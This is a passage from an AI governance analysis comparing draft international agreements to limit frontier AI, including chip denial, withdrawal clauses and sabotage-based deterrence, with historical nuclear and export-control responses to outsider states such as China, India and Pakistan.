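The agreement between the two figures offers limited reassurance, because the institute had little data on distillation and the seven-month average counts from public release. ChinaTalk adds about two months for the time American companies keep finished models to themselves. In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated the American advantage in computing power at about ten times, equivalent to one to two years.

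The institute estimated a share of the lead, while *f* is a share of the outsider's pace. The two are equal only if copying always halves the gap that the difference in computing power would leave. In that case, members at half pace would stay ahead for 26 months. If copying instead gives Chinese companies a fixed advantage of 6.5 months, the lead would be gone after 13 months. A fixed advantage is hard to sustain because there is less to copy as the gap closes, so the lead would probably last between 13 and 26 months.

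American companies are trying to stop the copying. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Alibaba had run a campaign of 151 million exchanges with its models, more than nine times the total it had earlier attributed to three Chinese companies. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect extraction. Anthropic's early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, but the company expects attackers to find ways around them. Chinese developers can still see the code a model writes and the actions it takes, which is much of what they need to train a coding agent.

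Stopping Chinese companies from copying would not necessarily let members slow down for longer. The lead would grow towards 13 months, but *f* would fall towards zero. Members at half pace would stay ahead for 26 months with a 13-month lead and no copying, the same as with a 6.5-month lead and *f* at one half. Members would gain certainty, however, because their plans would no longer depend on how well the outsider copies.

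ChinaTalk also considers a delay in public release, which is close to what Musk supported. If American companies kept each model private for six more months, Chinese companies would have nothing newer to copy in the meantime. The American lead in internal models might hold steady or grow, but capability would rise as fast as before, so the delay would not give safety researchers the time Amodei wants. Limits on computing power would shorten the lead, though by less than one might expect. If a 16-fold advantage, which is four doublings, gives a 13-month lead, halving American computing power would shorten it by a little over three months.

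### Can a lead ever be large enough?

Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Many wanted stricter export controls first, so that slowing would feel safer later. Qian concludes that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better", and warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulation. The alarm over K3, so soon after CAISI had measured a comfortable lead, supports this warning.

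Qian replies in part that many reasons for alarm have little to do with the lead in AI models. China produces about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but electricity does not replace the advanced chips China lacks. The return of well-known researchers to China has also attracted attention, yet of 100 researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Correcting such beliefs would help, but a government would still not know how large a lead is enough.

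ChinaTalk argues that the United States has enough of a lead to slow somewhat without an agreement with China, because Chinese progress would slow too. thezvi likewise thinks the American lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. Astral Codex Ten argues that safety rules use so few resources that they would barely affect the race. That is a good argument for testing and reporting requirements, which take up little of a company's computing power, but it does not apply to a deliberate cut to half pace, which is meant to slow a company substantially.

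Other critics doubt that anyone knows the size of the lead. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argued in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities the lead covers and how a small advantage in models would turn into military dominance. If they are right, a rule that allowed companies to slow until the lead fell to, say, three months would be hard to apply, and an alarming product launch could end the slowdown. The members could agree in advance which tests would measure the lead, but none of the competitor clauses does this.

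A larger lead might also make an agreement with China harder to reach. Researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute modeled a race between a leader and a follower, according to The New Indian Express. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it. This outcome ends when the follower comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when it runs short of chips. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any deal that would keep it permanently in second place. The measures that make American officials comfortable with slowing down may therefore give Chinese officials more reason to refuse a deal.

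## How draft AI agreements would treat states that do not sign

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, they would still need a plan for countries that stayed out. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese pause would last perhaps a couple of years before the next closest developer did. They work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at all mental tasks.

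Members can respond to an outsider's gain by freeing themselves from the limits, as the naval powers did in 1938, or by trying to stop the outsider. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) sets out terms for leaving. Scher and colleagues would deny the outsider chips and, as a last resort, use force. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that also relies on denying chips to outsiders. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that a moratorium would work and suggest that rivals threaten to disable each other's most dangerous AI projects.

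| Proposal | Who is inside | What happens when an outsider advances |
|---|---|---|
| Finke | NATO members and China | Members may leave at four months' notice |
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China, then as many others as possible | Members deny it chips, then impose sanctions, then use sabotage or force |
| Belfield | American allies that make chips, and buyers that accept inspection | Members stop selling it advanced chips |
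| Hendrycks and colleagues | Nobody | Rivals disable its project |

### Four months' notice

Finke imagines a treaty that caps the computing power anyone may use to train a model. Some countries with much weaker AI industries do not sign. He expects the members to press them to join, but he assumes they stay out so that he can test whether the treaty would survive. He also assumes that no member can switch off another's chips, so the main consequence of breaking the treaty is a damaged reputation.

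Finke bases his notice period on how fast an outsider could build a data centre. He considers a non-member that is well behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit, and starts building a facility for them. Once the facility is running, that country will be roughly level with the leading members, so they need to be free of the limit by then if they want to stay ahead. Finke takes the limit to be about what one American data centre contributes to a current frontier training run. The fastest plan for such a data centre, drawing a gigawatt of power, allows 12 months for construction, but one developer has finished a frontier facility in about four. He uses the shorter time and recommends four months' notice, which is shorter than the period in most of the 86 international agreements he compares it with.

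The calculation leaves no time for noticing the outsider. Suppose the building takes *B* months, the members need *D* months to notice it and decide to leave, and the notice period is *N* months. The members are free after *D* + *N* months, so they stay ahead only if

*N* ≤ *B* − *D*.

Both sides then need time to train a model, and those times roughly cancel out. If the outsider's data centre takes four months to build (*B*), Finke's notice period works only if the members give notice without delay (*D* is zero). In 1938 Britain and the United States took almost eight weeks from questioning Japan to giving notice. A similar delay would keep the members bound until about two months after the data centre was ready. If the building took 12 months, they would be free about six months before it was ready.

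Finke points out that members who could monitor computing power abroad would have advance warning of the chips, and that builders may get faster, especially if the limit is low enough for a small data centre to reach. Scher and colleagues propose such a limit, which a thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips could reach in 12 days, so four months' notice would be far too long.

### Whether to allow withdrawal at all

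Finke surveyed eight arms-control and environmental agreements and found that none specifies when the whole agreement ends. They mostly set out how one country may leave. He would allow withdrawal from an AI treaty only because a non-member might realistically build frontier AI, and would otherwise leave the clause out. He cites the relative success of the Washington naval treaty, which members could not leave for about its first 14 years, and the disputes over two later withdrawals. Many members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty still do not recognise North Korea's 2003 withdrawal. In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union that limited missile defences.

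President George W. Bush publicly explained the American withdrawal by saying that the treaty hindered defence against missile attacks by terrorists or "rogue" states. He was therefore leaving because of outsiders, which Finke wants to permit. Finke's advice also requires members to judge, when they sign, whether a dangerous outsider exists, and they would probably get this wrong if the outsider's capability gain was sudden.

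Finke also considers withdrawal a poor way to achieve safety. An outsider's progress does not make advanced AI less dangerous, so members who left would resume development without having solved the original problem.

### The rule on changed circumstances

Without a withdrawal clause, a member would have to rely on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work. Under the articles that Finke quotes, a country may leave if all the other parties consent. It may also leave if it can establish that the parties meant to allow withdrawal, or if the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. Failing that, it can argue that circumstances have changed fundamentally since the parties made the treaty. This argument has to meet three tests:

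- The parties did not foresee the change.
- The earlier circumstances were "an essential basis" of their consent to the treaty.
- The change radically transforms the extent of what they still have to do under it.

It is doubtful that this rule would cover a non-member with a realistic chance of overtaking the members, though Finke considers that a likely case for it. Negotiators who had discussed how to handle an outsider would have foreseen one. Each member would also have the same obligation as before, to keep its training runs under the limit, although meeting it would now be more dangerous. A member would have a better case if the treaty stated that everyone had signed on the assumption that no outsider was close behind. But governments willing to write that could just as easily write a withdrawal clause. A clause like the one in the 1963 test ban, under which each party judges for itself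 whether events justify leaving, is much easier to use.

### Denying chips to non-members

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek's R1 took. They would move every AI chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities with inspectors. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to anyone outside the agreement, and would need approval to sell outsiders other advanced chips. A non-member could still rent monitored chips in a member country, though Scher and colleagues suggest members could end this too.

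This denial is also the main reason to join. A country that accepts inspection can buy AI chips and go on running existing models, and the members might also offer it security and shared infrastructure. Buying chip-making machines, however, would require the approval of both the United States and China, because a country might join, build a chip industry and then leave. These two would also be the only initial members of the governing council, which could amend the agreement without anyone else's approval. Developing countries complained that the nuclear suppliers had written rules without them, and under this agreement they would be signing rules that two governments could later change.

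Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status would make it hard to admit as a member. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan follow the agreement without signing, as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose inspectors it admits under a separate arrangement.

A member could withdraw at 12 months' notice, but during that year it would have to give up its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or render them inoperable. Members would therefore have no practical way to match an outsider's gain. Scher and colleagues accept that these restrictions might not hold, because leaders may weigh the risk of a secret project elsewhere against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

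Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement is milder. An international agency modelled on the IAEA would check whether each country regulates its AI developers properly, and members would sell advanced chips in large quantities only to countries that passed. He wants to prevent "compute havens", countries that attract developers by leaving them unregulated. He expects American allies to set up the agency without China. A country that failed the check could qualify later.

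Few governments would have to take part in the agreement. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers of each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, while many steps in making AI chips each depend on a single company. Those companies are all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. He concedes that other countries might call the agreement an unfair division into haves and have-nots, and that large chip buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent it.

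### Force and sabotage

If denial failed, Scher and colleagues would let members take "Protective Actions" against anyone developing superintelligence, member or not. Except in an emergency, they would first try sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that, a member could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The member would have to publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and it could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

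The non-member under attack would have made no such promise and might well treat the strike as an act of war. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Stuxnet computer worm that destroyed Iranian enrichment centrifuges in 2010, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, the bombing of Iraq in 1998, and sanctions on North Korea. These precedents are weaker than they look because all three countries had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though North Korea had left by the time of the sanctions. The established nuclear powers never attacked the programmes of India or Pakistan, which had never signed, and in 1964 the United States considered striking China's installations but decided against it.

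Hendrycks and colleagues would base the whole system on threats of sabotage. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin covertly and escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and, finally, wider hostilities. Each country would hold back because it expected this response. The system has no members, so in principle it applies to any newcomer.

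Most of the criticism concerns whether the threat would work. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that sabotage would delay a project without stopping it. Developers save copies of a model during training and can restart from the last good one. Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, and a large AI project may spread its chips over many sites. In two war games that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both carried on more slowly. Two games are a small sample, and MIRI prefers the sort of agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted. Still, a country that believes superintelligence would let it dominate the world is unlikely to give up because of a delay. The threats would then have to extend beyond AI, which would raise the risk of war.

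*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that deterrence works only if the important governments already believe in it, and that "someone who doesn't get the word" is always a danger. This problem is worse with a country that nobody had taken seriously as an AI power, because its rivals would have had no reason to warn it. The paper concedes that a race without deterrence also raises the risk of escalation.

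Replying to their critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into lasting dominance. On this view, governments will probably threaten sabotage whatever anyone recommends, and the useful question is how to make the threats more stable. Others would reduce the incentive to attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes restraint on both sides, assurances and greater resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want countries to be able to withstand a rival's progress, partly so that fear of coming second does not lead to conflict. The two approaches conflict because an AI industry that could absorb attacks would be harder to deter by sabotage.

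### Noticing the gain in time

A four-month notice period is useful only if members see the data centre while it is under construction. Scher and colleagues calculated how quickly clusters of different sizes could reach their training limit, and rated how well satellites and aircraft would find them:

| Cluster, in H100 chips or equivalent | Time to reach the limit | Use of satellites and aircraft |
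|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Somewhat useful |
| 100 | 117 days | None listed |
| 16 | 2 years | None listed |

The largest clusters are easy to detect, but they can exceed the limit within a day, so members would have to find them before anyone switched them on. Smaller clusters would take longer to exceed it but are much harder to find. To find them, Scher and colleagues rely mostly on sales records, informants, interviews and inspections, though a non-member could refuse interviews and inspections. Their draft encourages members to spy on non-members but does not require it.

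Under this draft, once members had evidence, any one of them could take Protective Actions without a vote, and the council would review the decision afterwards. This would let members act quickly, but a member could start a war over weak evidence before any review.

Belfield proposes tracking the chips themselves. Each would have a unique number in a register, which could start with reports from just six companies, including Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC. Auditors would check samples. A chip could also be sent a coded signal from a known place, and if it took too long to answer, it was probably not where its owner claimed. These checks would reveal missing chips but not what anyone was doing with them.

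Denying new chips takes effect slowly, since the outsider keeps the chips it already has. Belfield argues that chips go out of date within years or even months, so nobody can stockpile an advantage for long. Chips that needed a regularly renewed certificate to keep working would allow a much faster response, but he left them for a later phase because engineers still had to develop the technology.

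AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that proponents of mutual sabotage underestimate how hard it is to observe a rival's progress. Hendrycks has said that fully automated AI research, done by thousands of AI systems, is one example of what should trigger an attack. He expects this stage to last months and to be visible. MIRI replies that it might pass much faster, and that automation increases gradually, so no single step would clearly justify an attack. Inspections would help, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to obtain them by threatening sabotage, and MIRI points out that such a threat is hard to make credible before anyone can see what the rival is doing.

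### Home-made chips

Finke's withdrawal clause gives members the same freedom whether the outsider bought, smuggled or made its chips, while denial depends entirely on how the outsider gets them.

Scher and colleagues are fairly confident that few countries could make their own advanced chips. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, one Dutch company makes the machines that print them, and two or three companies dominate the fast memory they need. China, which has a growing chip industry, is the most likely exception, but it is a member in their draft. The plan would be much weaker if China stayed out.

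Belfield expects China to stay out. Writing in 2024, he judged that smuggling was fairly insignificant and that a self-sufficient Chinese chip industry was years if not decades away. Both judgments now look too optimistic. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, many times the number of chips DeepSeek needed for V3's final training run. DeepSeek has since reportedly turned to Huawei's chips for training. Denying chips to a country may still restrict the number and size of the models it can train, but it is unlikely to stop a determined outsider from reaching the agreed limit.

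The location of a project's chips matters to a saboteur, even if their manufacturer does not. If the project ran on servers abroad, as Moonshot's allegedly did in Thailand, disabling it would mean attacking a country uninvolved in the dispute.

### Better algorithms

Better algorithms are a problem for all four proposals. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the calculations needed to train a model of a given ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 in three years to finish in the same time. Satellites can easily find the larger cluster but would probably miss the smaller one. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the calculations needed by about as much as two years of typical progress.

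An outsider with better algorithms could overtake the members while staying below their limit. It would build no new data centre, so Finke's calculation would not apply. Belfield admits that his scheme makes much less sense if algorithms improve a lot or if developers learn to train models across many scattered sites. Sabotage has the same weakness, because a small project is hard to find and cheap to rebuild.

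Of the four drafts, only the one by Scher and colleagues proposes a direct remedy, a ban on research that would make general AI systems more capable or much cheaper to train. Members could not publish, fund or teach such research, and they would keep track of their own researchers, of whom about 5,000 work at the leading companies. The ban would not bind a non-member, but it would cut off the papers and training that its researchers now get from abroad. The agreement's technical staff could also immediately lower the training limit for up to thirty days without the council's approval. The lower limit would restrain only members, but it would also help them spot progress that their own rules had failed to stop.

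An outsider could also publish its model, after which destroying its data centre would achieve little. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using models whose weights are already public, and would limit only large-scale retraining. Members who first learned of Kimi K3 at its release would have had eleven days to stop its weights from spreading. Under Finke's clause, they would have had to wait four months before training their own models above the limit.

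## What the cases share and where they differ

In most of the cases between 1938 and 2026, members worked out their response only after the gain, whereas the draft AI agreements set out in advance how members would respond to an outsider. The table compares ten of these cases. Times run from when the governments concerned first learned of the gain or, in the 1938 case, from when they first formally questioned Japan about it. The last column gives the situation five years after that date.

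| Gain | Outsider | First national measure | Common rule | Main content | Five years on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversized battleships, 1938 | Japan | Almost 8 weeks | 5 months | Members raise their own size limit | Nothing, because of the war |
| First nuclear test, 1960 | France | None | None | Members continue their testing pause | Pause over since 1961 |
| First nuclear test, 1964 | China | 3 weeks (a US policy review) | 3 years 8 months | Treaty against further spread | Open for signature, not yet in force |
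| Nuclear test, 1974 | India | Within 13 days | 17½ months | Conditions on nuclear sales | Guidelines in force, group inactive |
| Secret purchases for enrichment, 1976 | Pakistan | About 2 years | About 16 years | Controls on ordinary industrial parts | National controls only |
| Quieter submarines and illegal machine sales, 1985 | Soviet Union | 17 months | 25 months | Stricter enforcement, shorter lists | Enforcement in force, lists much shorter |
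| Hidden weapons programme, 1991 | Iraq | UN inspections already under way | 9 months | Dual-use list, full-scope safeguards | Both in force |
| Nuclear tests, 1998 | India and Pakistan | 2 days | No new rule | American sanctions | Nuclear sanctions waived |
| DeepSeek R1, 2025 | DeepSeek | 10 days | None | Limits on the app | So far: Italy's ban in force after a year |
| Kimi K3, 2026 | Moonshot AI | 18 weeks | None | Limits on rented computing power | So far: in force since November 19 |

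The R1 row leaves out the 2025 American chip rules because DeepSeek was probably not the main reason for them. The link between K3 and the November rule is also weak.

### Rules for the next outsider

In most of these cases, the members closed the route the outsider had used, but too late to affect that outsider. China kept its bomb, and members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) tried to stop other countries from building one. India also kept its plutonium, though the suppliers set conditions for later buyers.

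Nicholas Miller argues in *Stopping the Bomb* that the nuclear tests by China in 1964 and India in 1974 changed American policy because officials feared that other countries would follow. Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) debated this with Miller in a set of reviews. The best evidence for Miller's argument is a change in American intelligence estimates. In 1963 analysts thought that India probably would not start a weapons programme if China tested. Soon after the Chinese test, they thought the chances were better than even that it would.

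Andrew Coe, one of the reviewers, suggests that the tests mattered because they exposed weaknesses in the existing rules. China's test showed that a country with modest industry could build a bomb, and India's showed that peaceful nuclear exports could help a country build one. Coe's explanation overlaps with Miller's, since a gap in the rules is more alarming if other countries are likely to use it. Miller's explanation better accounts for the pressure Washington put on South Korea and Pakistan after 1974, while Coe's better accounts for what the new rules contained.

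### Plans made in advance

Governments acted fastest when they already had the legal power to act. American sanctions took two days in 1998 because a law passed four years earlier required them. Italy's regulator took ten days to act against DeepSeek under existing data protection law. Britain took about two years to add inverters to its control list, which it had to do before it could stop their sale to Pakistan.

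The suppliers took 13 months to negotiate common rules in 1991–92 and 15 months in 1974–75, even though 27 governments took part in the later talks and only seven in the earlier ones. The later rules came nine months after Iraq's admission, while the earlier ones came 17½ months after India's test, mostly because the talks began four months before Iraq's admission but 2½ months after India's test. The shock of the discovery therefore did little to speed up the talks.

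Three cases count against the idea that a plan is enough:

- **China, 1964.** The central bargain of the NPT dated from 1961, but the dispute over a joint NATO nuclear force still held the treaty up.
- **The Soviet machine tools.** CoCom had control lists, a committee and decades of practice, but the response took two years because Japan and Norway doubted the American accusation.
- **Kimi K3.** The House of Representatives had passed a bill on rented computing power six months before the model appeared, but a dispute inside the administration delayed the rule.

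A plan saves drafting time, but it does not help much if an important government opposes it or doubts the evidence. The naval limit of 1938 was the fastest common rule, and the only one with a treaty deadline, after which every member would be free to build what it liked. The deadline gave the United States and Britain a reason to settle within three months, although they disagreed about the figure.

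### Control of supply

Members can deny an outsider only what it needs from them. Japan built its own battleships, and France and China, at least by the time of their tests, were building their bombs largely without help from the three powers that had stopped testing. Members did not respond mainly by cutting off supplies in these three cases, but they did against India, Pakistan, Iraq and the Chinese AI developers, all of which were buying from them.

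Whether denial works also depends on how many other suppliers could sell. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, describes the spread of nuclear weapons as the result of a market with suppliers, buyers and "thwarters", governments that try to block sales. Without a cartel to regulate transfers, more suppliers enter the market and compete harder. This is why the Americans worked hard to bring France into the London talks.

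Miller's evidence suggests that the effort worked on governments. Before 1980, America's European allies exported enrichment or reprocessing technology to seven countries, including Pakistan, Iraq and Brazil. He finds no clear case of a European government doing so afterwards. Jayita Sarkar, a historian who reviewed his book, is more skeptical. She points out that suppliers and their companies were eager to sell, and that many nuclear goods also had civilian uses. The cases of Pakistan and Iraq support her point, because both countries bought much of what they needed from private companies.

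Iraq is the main case against the claim that strong rules need a concentrated supply. Many companies made the 65 or so dual-use items that the suppliers listed in 1992, but the governments still agreed on a strict common rule. A handful of companies control the supply of AI chips, yet the American restriction on Nvidia's H20 chip lasted only three months. The United States had imposed it alone and could lift it alone, at the request of a company that was losing sales, whereas weakening the suppliers' rules in 2008 required the consent of 45 governments. Concentrated supply makes denial more effective, but it does not make governments more willing to persist.

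### Rivals with a shared interest

The nuclear rules needed cooperation between Washington and Moscow, which were rivals in most other ways. In the 1950s they shared nuclear technology with allies such as France and China, and soon afterwards they worked together to create the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to the Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019).

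Coe and Vaynman (2015) explain the change in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* with a game-theory model of countries deciding whether to build a bomb. Most countries in the model will give up nuclear weapons if they expect others to do the same, and a few have to be forced. The superpowers can force only a few, so they also need the voluntary bargain. They need each other's cooperation too. If the United States let its allies build nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union would let its own allies do the same, and both superpowers would lose influence over their allies. Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers learned this when France became a difficult ally for Washington and China became one for Moscow.

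Data on how the superpowers reacted when countries failed to join the NPT or broke its rules support the model's predictions. This is good evidence about enforcement once the treaty existed, but weaker evidence about why the superpowers began to cooperate, the part that other scholars dispute.

Miller argues that China's test changed American policy and France's had little to do with it. The historian Leopoldo Nuti gives more weight to Soviet fear of a West German bomb and to the growth of the Soviet arsenal, which left both superpowers vulnerable to attack. In Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), Nuti also cites research by Balazs Szalontai showing that Soviet concern was selective. Moscow did not criticise India's 1974 test, partly because a nuclear India could help balance China.

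Rivals may also need to bargain with other countries one at a time. In *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, Verdier treats the spread of nuclear weapons as many separate contests between neighbours, in which each side is tempted to arm although both would be better off if neither did. He argues that the superpowers could support a general treaty with a suitable mix of threats and bribes. The favours that France sought before joining the London talks are a small example.

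When the outsider is itself the rival, the remaining members of a regime can agree among themselves on what to withhold or how far to loosen their own limits. The allies in CoCom agreed on stricter enforcement against the Soviet Union, and the naval powers agreed in the 1938 protocol on a new limit without Japan. Rivals need to agree with each other when each could supply or protect an outsider that the other wants to stop. R1 and K3 are closer to the CoCom case, since China's government has little reason to help the United States hold back Chinese companies.

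A shared interest can also fade. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, published in January 2026, notes that Russia once helped negotiate limits on Iran's nuclear programme and supported sanctions against North Korea. Russia now relies on arms from both countries for its war in Ukraine and resists pressure on them.

### When the outsider becomes useful

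Russia's change of position fits a pattern seen in American policy. The United States waived its last nuclear sanctions when it needed Pakistan in 2001, and sought an exemption for India when it wanted a partner against China. Similarly, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, President Carter's defense secretary, Harold Brown, said that the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being", according to Maddux and Macdonald's forum.

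The target country's usefulness does not explain every reversal. The United States eased the 1998 sanctions well before it needed Pakistan's help, and China had not become a closer partner when Washington lifted the H20 restriction. In both cases the measures had begun to hurt the United States, through lost wheat sales in 1998 and China's control over rare earths in 2025.

A useful outsider does not always get its way either. Russia was friendly with India throughout the 1990s and wanted to sell it reactors, but could not repeal the suppliers' 1992 condition by itself.

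Whether a measure names a target seems to matter at least as much. The suppliers' guidelines of 1975, their conditions of 1992, and the Japanese and Norwegian export laws of 1987 all applied to a whole class of buyers or exporters, and all lasted at least five years. The 1998 sanctions, the American penalties on Toshiba Machine and the H20 restriction each had a specific target, and none lasted as long. Canada's break with India after 1974 is an exception, and Italy's ban on DeepSeek may become another. A government has less reason to reconsider a general rule each time its relations with one country improve.

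Official attention fades faster than either kind of measure. Matthew Fuhrmann, another reviewer of Miller's book, points out that the Nixon administration had largely lost interest in nonproliferation by 1969, five years after China's test. Miller agrees but replies that Nixon still ratified the NPT, which the previous administration had negotiated.

### Sanctions and the programmes that never began

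Most of the measures in the table did not stop the outsider. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that such a record understates what sanctions achieve. He used global statistics from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American nonproliferation sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He finds that since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat credible, sanctions have rarely stopped a programme already under way, but they have deterred countries that depended heavily on the United States from starting one.

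According to Saunders and colleagues, sanctions ended only three of 22 continuing programmes in Miller's data. Fuhrmann compares judging sanctions this way to judging a speed limit by the number of fines, without counting the drivers who slowed down. A government that starts a programme despite the threat of sanctions has usually decided that the bomb is worth them, so imposing them seldom changes its mind. The exceptions are governments that misjudged the threat. South Korea and Taiwan, for instance, started before the American laws of the 1970s and gave up when they faced real pressure.

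The main difficulty is that several changes came close together, which makes it hard to separate their effects. The NPT came into force in 1970, the suppliers agreed on their guidelines in 1975, and the tougher American laws followed soon after. Miller replies that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started weapons programmes between 1970 and 1976, when the treaty existed but the laws did not. This is useful evidence, though it covers only six years. He also argues that supplier controls alone cannot explain why countries aligned with the United States no longer started programmes while some others still did.

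If Miller is right, the table understates the value of a firm response, because countries deterred by the threat of one never became cases. Such a threat works only if the target depends on the country making it and believes that country will act. Chinese AI companies depended on American chips in 2025, but a restriction that ended after three months gave them little reason to take the next one seriously.

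### Israel and the gains that drew no response

Each of the ten cases became public and led to at least some debate among governments, so the table overstates how often an outsider's gain produces a response. Israel's nuclear programme led to a serious debate in Washington but almost no action.

Israel secretly began building its nuclear site at Dimona in 1958, and the United States worked out its purpose in December 1960, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel's Nuclear Arsenal* (2006). The pace of the work still surprised American officials. In November 1968 Paul Warnke, a senior Pentagon official, told Israel's ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, that the United States had learned facts that came as a "surprise and shock" (Burr and Cohen, *DOD's Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969*, 2014).

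Israel had promised not to be the first country to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East. Warnke thought this ruled out having all the parts of a bomb, while Rabin thought it ruled out only testing a bomb or officially announcing one. In 1969 the State and Defense Departments wanted Israel to sign the NPT and stop its weapons work, and the Pentagon was ready to delay delivery of Phantom fighter jets to press Israel to do so.

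Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, at first seemed to agree. By July he was arguing that secrecy would be enough as a minimum, since "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". Nixon refused to use the jets as leverage. He met Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, alone on September 26, and neither country's archives seem to hold a record of what they agreed. According to the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006), Nixon had decided that Washington could tolerate an undeclared Israeli bomb.

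Israel's row in the table would show no first measure and no common rule. India's single explosion in 1974 led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, yet Israel's capability was well ahead of what India showed. According to a July 1969 memorandum to Nixon, quoted by The Washington Times (2009), Israel was expected to have ten missiles with nuclear warheads by the end of 1970.

Miller thinks that Israel drew a weaker response because it did not test. When a country keeps its bomb secret, other governments are unsure what it has and can avoid the subject. American officials seem to have drawn the same conclusion, since they later asked South Africa and Pakistan not to test or declare their weapons either. But Israel was also a friend of the United States, as was France, which tested openly in 1960 and met no penalty from the other nuclear powers. Secrecy and friendship probably both helped Israel,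 but one case is not enough to tell which mattered more.

AI has had a milder case of delayed response. Investors and governments paid little attention to DeepSeek's V3 until the company released R1 a month later. A company that kept a much stronger model for its own use might get no response at all.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Six of the ten cases are nuclear, and they are connected. India's 1974 test led to the creation of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which tightened its rules after the discovery in Iraq and loosened them again with the 2008 exemption. The cases therefore offer fewer separate lessons than their number suggests. It is also uncertain whether the nuclear lessons apply to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI governance and found that they repeatedly describe large differences between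 the two fields.

#### Knowing that a gain has happened

A nuclear explosion leaves little doubt that a country can set one off, but with Kimi K3 it was less clear whether Moonshot had caught up, because the answer depended on whether the test was website coding or hacking.

The cases without explosions are better guides here. In 1938 the members acted before they had settled the facts about Japan's battleships, and in 1987 they acted before they had settled why Soviet submarines had become quieter.

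#### Plutonium and software

Bomb material is scarce, and a supplier that refuses to sell the equipment for making it can slow a buyer for years. Training an AI model also takes a great deal of equipment, but once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy them at almost no cost. The suppliers' 1975 guidelines required inspection of any copy a buyer made of an imported plant, but nobody could inspect every copy of a downloaded model.

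Advanced chips are a closer match for plutonium because they are physical objects and few companies can make them. Hatz gives this as the reason many proposals focus on chips. According to one study, verifying an AI agreement could become no harder than verifying nuclear ones if inspectors focused on hardware. But chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and the release of a model's weights has no direct nuclear counterpart. Chip controls could therefore slow the training of the next model without affecting models already released.

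#### Speed and private developers

Almost 18 months passed between the releases of R1 and K3, about as long as seven governments needed in 1974–75 to agree on their first guidelines. AI negotiators working at that speed would have finished a rule responding to R1 at about the time K3 came out.

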